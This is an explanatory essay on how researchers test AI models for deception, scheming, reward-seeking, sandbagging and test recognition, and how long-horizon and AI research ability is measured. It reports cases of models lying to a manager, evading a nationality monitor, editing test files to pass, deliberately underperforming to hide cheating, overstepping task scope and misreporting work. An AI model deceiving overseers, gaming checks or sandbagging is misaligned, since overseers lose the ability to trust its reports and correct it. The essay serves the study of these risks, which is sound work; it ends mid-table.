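One way to tell these cases apart is to vary what the user can see. An assistant that claims success even when the user can see the log is probably acting out of habit. If it makes the claim only when the user can't see the log, it seems to be responding to what the user knows. Smith and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind. They also use words like "believes" and "wants" in a practical sense, so that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour.

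Even on this view, beliefs are hard to identify. Someone who knows what an animal wants can often infer its beliefs from its behavior, and it is fairly safe to assume that animals want food and safety. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements.

### Why deception detectors lack reliable examples

A deception detector is a method for flagging deceptive intent, perhaps by looking for patterns in a model's internal activity or by asking the model follow-up questions. To test a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give three reasons for thinking that the field lacks such examples.

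A reflex can look like a strategy. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any idea of what they think. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and such a model probably isn't reasoning about what Alice thinks either. Another case is harder to classify. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

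The second is role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, with ramrod posture and an unwavering gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest, although an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

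The third is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think it had come to believe it, which would make its false statements honest. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

If a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, states a plan to mislead the user, researchers can usually label its response as deceptive. But if they rely only on such statements, they will label deceptive responses as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector that only recognises stated plans will then get a perfect score against these labels.

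The argument about detectors is convincing, but it doesn't show that developers must establish intent before they act. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can measure and reduce many misleading behaviours without deciding whether those behaviours are strategic. Intent matters most for predicting what a model will do when oversight changes. A model that claims success out of habit will probably do so in the next test too, whereas one that responds to what its overseers know may behave well whenever they are watching.

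### Staged scenarios

Most tests for scheming (using deception to get around safety tests and controls) put a model in a situation where deception would benefit it. In an early test, Apollo Research, which specialises in this kind of testing, had a model work as a trading bot and gave it an inside tip that company policy forbade it to use. If the model traded on the tip, its manager asked whether it had used inside information, which gave it a chance to lie.

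A lie to the manager is easy to identify, because the tip and the trade are both on record. Smith and colleagues object that the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona, so it may be playing a dishonest trader for an audience it believes knows the story is fiction. The test shows that the model can keep up a false story, but doesn't establish that it would deceive a real employer.

Newer tests use many more scenarios. Gram, the system described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, turns short descriptions into simulated environments where a model can act over many turns. Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI running the scenario acted as a red-teamer. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5 models.

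At rates this low, a tester who made 30 runs would see no misbehaviour about half the time. The rate also depends on the instructions. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. A company that gives its sales agent that kind of instruction might see much more deception than an average over varied scenarios would suggest.

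### Testing the skills that deception requires

Staged scenarios don't separate a model's ability to deceive from its propensity to do so. A model that behaves honestly may be unable to deceive, or able but not inclined to. To measure ability alone, a tester can tell the model to deceive and count how often it succeeds. Role-play doesn't invalidate this test, because a model that fools a monitor while playing a part has still fooled the monitor.

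OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* illustrates the difference between ability and inclination. It reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning when told to do so, yet broke restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inclination seemed to have fallen.

Google DeepMind tests two skills that underlie strategic deception, using challenges from a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as how people are monitoring it. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. If so, a model that lacks either skill is unlikely to be dangerous in this way, whatever its aims.

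Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company concluded that the model had not reached the relevant threshold. But there were only four stealth challenges, and if they were a random sample of stealth tasks, one success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 75%. The company called this kind of testing nascent and had not yet tied the results to explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

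Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, tracked levels are meant to catch significant but not severe harm, and reaching one triggers a risk assessment and a proportionate response.

### Measuring a hidden aim in o3

Another approach is to work with models whose aims the researchers already know, because they trained them in. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used such models to validate a test and then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. (The grader is the automated process that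 scores a model's work in training.)

Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a good grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers had to create a conflict, which they did like this:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
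2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

If R(grader wants f) is the rate of behaviour f in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and R(grader opposes f) is the rate in the other copy, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f) − R(grader opposes f)

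A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Most of the behaviours were trivial, such as using single or double quotation marks in code, so that the model had no other reason to prefer one. (For these, the researchers compared log-odds instead of plain rates, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

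| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model OpenAI released. The numbers also come from a single training run.

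The experiment largely provides the evidence about aims that Smith and colleagues ask for, since changing one of the model's beliefs changed its behaviour. But that belief was about the grader, so to show that the model broke its promise *in order to* mislead the supervisor, the researchers would also have to vary what the supervisor could find out. In one transcript, the late version called its own plan "explicit deception", which is strong evidence about that run, though the researchers chose it as an example.

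### Do planted motives resemble natural ones?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had only partly overcome this. That is plausible, but the check is weaker evidence that the test works if wrong results can be attributed to the model.

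They also doubt that planted motives are much like natural ones. Their fairly small amount of training data probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences, whereas a natural motive would have formed over a long training run, alongside the model's other abilities. Smith and colleagues raise a related problem. Models trained to lie often admit it when asked, so a detector can catch them by asking a question that might not work on a more determined deceiver.

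Two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety group, come closer to the natural case because they weren't shown examples of pleasing a grader. Redwood rewarded them for passing coding tests, and they learned to cheat by changing the test files. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for a cheating version and 2 for the original. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

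In the o3 experiment, the researchers planted only a belief, and any motive came from OpenAI's ordinary training. It is uncertain whether the belief took hold. The models could usually recite the planted facts when asked directly, but on some tasks they rarely brought them up. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that finding no reward-seeking in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the set-up was poor. They add that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

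### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize a test. They showed each model 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a real need or an assessment. For each model, they used the questions, up to five, that best brought out this ability.

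The reported score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed-weight families, the newest model scored highest.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate comparison, six models judged real conversations and gave an average rating of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means "test", so they called genuine use a test roughly half the time. Their high ratings for well-known benchmarks, above 0.83 on some, therefore partly reflect a tendency to rate anything as a test. AUROC corrects for much of this because it compares ratings of tests with ratings of real use.

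Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Evidence on what models notice unprompted is less complete. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, because models can respond to a test without mentioning it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

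Gemini models typically acted more safely when they recognised that a Gram scenario was a test, but sometimes that recognition led them to misbehave. A model may reason that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A staged scenario can therefore overstate or understate misconduct, and a tester who sees only the final misconduct rate can't tell which.

### What sandbagging does to negative results

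A model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability could also fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This would undermine the evidence on hacking, self-replication and weapons, because that evidence mostly depends on the models having tried to do well.

In a made-up example, testers think a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and their test misses the ability 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to about 9%. But if a model with the ability would hide it 20% of the time, a failure still leaves a 22% chance that the model has it. Even a test that never misses the ability when the model is trying would only lower this to 17%. Extra attempts reduce the risk that the model fails by bad luck, but they don't help if it holds back every time.

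A working exploit still proves ability, but negative results, such as GPT-5.1's 85 failed attempts at self-replication or the absence of any top rating from Anthropic's weapons experts, could be due to sandbagging. In a laboratory trial, a model could sandbag by giving participants subtly bad advice that makes their experiments fail. The models in the Active Site trial did give bad advice, but nothing suggests that it was deliberate.

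Sandbagging has been documented, but there is no good estimate of how often it happens on tests of dangerous abilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding that it had cheated, but the same behaviour would also hide an ability. The AI news site Transformer reported that, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI said they were very worried that it was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. This worry is informed, but it doesn't measure how often sandbagging happens.

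A model may also underperform for a harmless reason. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, a user asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, a virology question and claimed that the right answer would help them build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose. This looks like a clumsy refusal, but a program that graded only the chosen letter would record the wrong answer as ignorance. Developers can reduce this problem by testing versions without safety training, as Anthropic does for biology.

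Detecting concealed sandbagging is harder, and the practice cases have the same weakness as other planted behaviour. A team at AISI has built "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Smith and colleagues think these models are probably following a reflex, so a detector that catches them might still miss a model that reasons about when to fail. Developers can also train the suspect model on the task, which rewards the performance it may be holding back. If its score then jumps, it may have been sandbagging, or it may have just learned the skill. This ambiguity may not matter much for a safety decision, because either way the developer learns what the model can do after a little training.

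A model would need some situational awareness to hide it in the same way, which is a reason to trust early failures more than later ones. But models seem to learn to recognise tests before they gain the harder skills. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 3 of its 11 situational awareness challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models released before and after it, scored 0.76 and 0.87 at telling tests from real use.

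### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, tests do find deception, and companies act on the results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

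Neither of these requires a theory of the model's intentions, because testers can compare the model's report with a record of its actions, and its actions with its instructions. OpenAI could also compare the model with an earlier one, so it didn't need to know how much deception is too much in absolute terms. A model that misreports its work is unsafe to rely on, whether it does so out of habit or deliberately.

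The decision is weaker evidence that tests would catch a model that deceives well. GPT-6.1 Astra failed openly, and a model that was better at recognising evaluations might have passed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, as Transformer notes. It may not cheat, or it may have recognised the temptation as a test. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects more broadly to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from scores on everyday tasks. The objection is fair if the conclusion is that the model has good aims, but it has less force against the narrower claim that one model misbehaves less than another in the situations tested.

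### Anthropic's case that covert abilities are unlikely

If no single test can rule out strategic deception, several kinds of evidence might do so together. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report takes this approach, arguing from several lines of evidence that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The company had set out an earlier version in February, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which rests on three claims:

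- Prior expectations: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of deliberately producing subtly misaligned models all make a dangerous hidden aim unlikely.
- Alignment assessment: tests before release found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
- Inability to undermine the assessment: the model was not reliable enough on complex tasks, among other limits, to have fooled those tests.

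This reasoning is sensible because a model would have to acquire a harmful aim, keep it hidden through many different tests and avoid slips in everyday use. Evidence against any of these steps supports the argument. The third claim also addresses the obvious objection to the second.

The strength of the case depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. Suppose each of three lines had a 20% chance of missing a model with strong covert abilities. If their errors were unrelated, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if there were also a 10% chance that the model could recognise and pass every test it met, the combined chance of a miss would be about 11%, mostly because of that shared weakness.

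Anthropic's lines of evidence have some weaknesses. Experience with earlier models comes largely from earlier assessments, which those models might also have recognised as tests. Evidence that a model is unreliable on complex tasks comes partly from capability tests, where it might have deliberately underperformed. The difficulty of producing misaligned models on purpose is reassuring only if planted motives resemble natural ones, which Højmark and colleagues doubt. They also found that o3 became more attentive to the grader as training went on, which complicates the point about training incentives. However, the model they studied had none of the safety training that Anthropic's released models receive.

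Evidence from outside formal tests is harder to fake. People use these models for real work every day, and a model that pretended to be unreliable in that work would have to do so almost everywhere, including in training, where poor work receives less reward. Monitoring a model's internal activity also provides partly independent evidence, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes.

The claim about unreliability will get weaker as models improve, even if the evidence for it was good in February. According to The Next Web, the August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

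## How can long-term planning and research ability be measured?

Anthropic cited its models' unreliability on long, complex tasks as part of its case that they had not fooled its tests. Reliability on such tasks is hard to measure, and it gets harder as the plans get longer.

The result of a long plan, like the ten-year plan in the earlier example, arrives when the model is long out of date. It also depends partly on luck, and because it happens only once, nobody can see what a different plan would have achieved.

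Averaging out the luck would take many projects. Suppose a good planner's projects succeed 60% of the time and a mediocre planner's 50%. By the formula used earlier for laboratory trials, a tester would need about 385 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with short software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes test rounds of about 1,000 attempts, which take one to two weeks including checks. But a company that finishes ten projects a year would need nearly 40 years to test each planner.

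### Expensive answers and disputed answers

Some long tasks are hard to check only because the test takes a lot of work to set up. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can send inputs to. Models have rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code, a task that the benchmark's main engineer guesses would take an unaided person several weeks. Once the test is set up, a computer can compare the two programs' outputs, which leaves little room to dispute the result.

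With other tasks, experts would still disagree after seeing all the evidence. If a laboratory spends a year on a new training method and it fails, some will think the idea was bad and others will think it was reasonable to try. To settle the argument, they would need to know how the rejected ideas would have turned out. A bigger testing budget can pay for more graders, but if well-informed graders disagree, the score depends partly on which graders were chosen.

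A real long-term plan usually contains both kinds of task. Testers have mostly dealt with this by measuring something narrower.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known substitute uses long tasks with clear answers. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it like this:

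1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Each model attempts each task six times, usually with automatic scoring.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
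4. The value of h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t = h. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is 1, it is a quarter as long.

The horizon measures difficulty and doesn't show how long a model can work unattended. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

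METR published new measurements in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. (AISI's hacking horizons use the same idea with a tight limit on computing.)

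By then, the older set of tasks had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Understanding AI reported that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating made the estimates even less certain. METR calculated three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

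Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but the human times for those tasks are harder to establish, since few people will spend weeks on a test. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that measurement is becoming more difficult. Even for the older tasks, corrections to the human times can lower or raise the estimated horizons. METR estimated in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions that allowing for random error could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

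The growth rate is more reliable. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are off by the same factor, every horizon shifts by the same proportion and the growth rate doesn't change. The growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to better professionals. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

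A steadily doubling time horizon doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

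### What clear answers leave out

A more basic criticism is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that long software projects contain more "fuzzy" work, meaning work that is hard to evaluate, than short ones do. Benchmark designers leave this work out, so the long tasks that remain are unusually easy to evaluate. Models are also better at tasks where they can judge their own progress. If both points are right, time horizons overstate what models can do on long projects, and the overstatement grows with length.

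METR's own evidence supports the criticism, since it found that models perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Internal company data also support it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's real work, at most a tenth of a working week.

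*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap higher. It finds that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times Google's. But other people made these extrapolations, and METR didn't measure the horizons itself. Part of any such gap also arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and they take longer than a company's own staff would. A job that METR counts as eight hours might take three hours for an employee who knows the code.

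One remedy is to collect fuzzy tasks as a by-product of real work. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests that engineers save a copy of their project and a rough specification before they start. When they finish, an AI can turn these into a task with marking criteria. Having just done the job, the engineer can check the marking with little effort. But engineers who would have made different design choices may still disagree about the grade.

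### Simulated businesses

A simulation can test long-term planning faster than real time and can be run repeatedly. In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, emails suppliers and sets prices. The model's score is what the business is worth at the end.

In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Models that did well for months could misread a delivery date and never recover. In one run, Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns are useful evidence about long-term reliability that short tests would not reveal.

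The simulation avoids most of the problems with the ten-year plan. Testers get results within days, can repeat the same year as many times as their budget allows, and can try different plans in the same market. But the market is artificial. Its customers respond to prices according to a formula, so a model might do well by exploiting a quirk in that formula. Nobody knows how well profit in the simulation predicts profit in a real market. Success at selling simulated snacks is also only weak evidence that a model could carry out a plan to gain power, which other people would notice and resist.

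### Real projects and human judges

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead of automatic scoring so that it can test AI agents on more realistic work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent gets the same brief and files, and the judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

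The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.2 attempted all 240 projects, the 95% interval for its success rate is roughly 35% to 48%, so chance does not explain the rise since 2025 or the lead over the other two models.

Judging may become less reliable as scores rise. Judges will easily agree when almost every submission is broken or incomplete. When an agent succeeds on two projects in five, close calls are more common, and judges may disagree about whether a logo or an animation is as good as the original.

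The index also tests little of the kind of planning that worries safety researchers. A client has already decided what to make and gathered the materials, and the agent never has to change its goal because of something that happens months into a project. Tasks that assume more context seem to be harder. Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on work from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

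### AI research as a mixed case

Developers watch one long-term ability, AI research, especially closely. A model that could do all of it might build its own successor, and progress could become too fast for people to oversee.

Some of this work is easy to check because the goal is to lower a measurable number, such as a program's running time or a model's training loss (how badly it predicts its training data). For example, one of METR's tests is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible.

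Testers can also run controlled trials on such tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI. It also doesn't test the ability to choose what to work on, because METR had already decided that this script was worth speeding up.

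The ability to decide what is worth doing is hard to measure. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers would score. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests judged models by human opinion, so a model with good but unusual ideas could score badly. That seems unlikely to explain a complete failure, though it would matter more if the results were close.

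Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement one decision at a time. It took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This kind of test can be repeated many times and gives quick results, but a series of sensible next steps can still lead to a project that nobody needed. Beating the researcher would also be easier than usual if many of the difficult points were places where the researcher had gone wrong.

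### Measuring the pace of a whole laboratory

Another approach is to measure how fast a company is improving its models, rather than how the models perform on single tasks. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy does this for its "Critical" threshold on AI self-improvement. A model meets the threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress previously sustained, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

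A threshold based on pace reflects how well research directions are chosen, because bad choices slow progress. But the measurement comes late, since a laboratory that waits for several months of fivefold progress will already have built much more powerful models. Someone also has to decide what counts as a generation and separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that gives results sooner. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the measure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how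 staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI could do most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised.

The ratings may be wrong because Claude rated Claude's work, and similar models may share the same mistaken idea of what leading means. The work records may also leave out the conversations in which people decided what to do. The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once Claude moves from collaborating to leading. More than 90% of the work was already at least collaborative, so small shifts in many tasks could change the percentage a lot.

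Even a perfect rating wouldn't show how fast research is progressing. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The true figure could be much higher if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or lower if the delays come from waiting for computers to finish experiments.

Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely, depending on what they measure. The table combines Anthropic's figure for code, Cotra's account of what staff report, and METR's results as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

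| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Researchers' informal estimates of how much internal models help them | about 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer each day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| The same calculation with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Self-reports are no more reliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its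 questions.

The large and small numbers could still both be roughly right. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment, uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). If computing grows as before, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times the labour. She estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now because good ideas get harder to find. Her estimate is close to the researchers' figure of 12 but only weakly confirms it, since different assumptions could give a very different answer.

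### What outside testers can establish

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges are too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold of 2, though Cotra thinks it had. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

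The index combines benchmark scores, so it has the same bias towards clear answers as time horizons, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7. There is also a dispute over whether progress is accelerating or merely jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

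METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended disagreement over the findings.

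Testing from outside the company is more independent but gives even less certainty. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, but the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on checkable tasks. It judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but called that judgement uncertain. METR can test whether a model trains a small network faster than the previous model did, but to assess a model's choice of what to research, it still depends on a few open-ended tasks and on what Anthropic's staff choose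 to report.

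## Are the more dangerous capabilities the harder ones to check?

Ten-year plans and open-ended research are hard to check, and many people count them among the most dangerous things an AI might do well. Hacking is dangerous too, but a program can often check within seconds whether it succeeded. The table grades seven hazards on the five questions about checkability to see whether the more dangerous ones are harder to check. A score of 2 is good for the tester, 1 is middling and 0 is bad.

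| Hazard | Is the outcome clear? | Is a check cheap and quick? | Can testers repeat it? | Is it safe and legal? | Is the measure close to the harm? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 2: the attack works or fails | 2: hours of computing | 2: as often as the budget allows | 1: models have escaped | 1: real flaws, no active defenders | 8 |
| Replication | 2: the copy answers or it doesn't | 2: about an hour per copy | 2: dozens of runs per model | 1: closed networks only | 0: nobody hunts the copies | 7 |
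| Persuasion | 2: opinions move on a scale | 1: thousands of paid participants | 2: thousands of conversations | 1: not in a real election | 0: a survey answer is not social harm | 6 |
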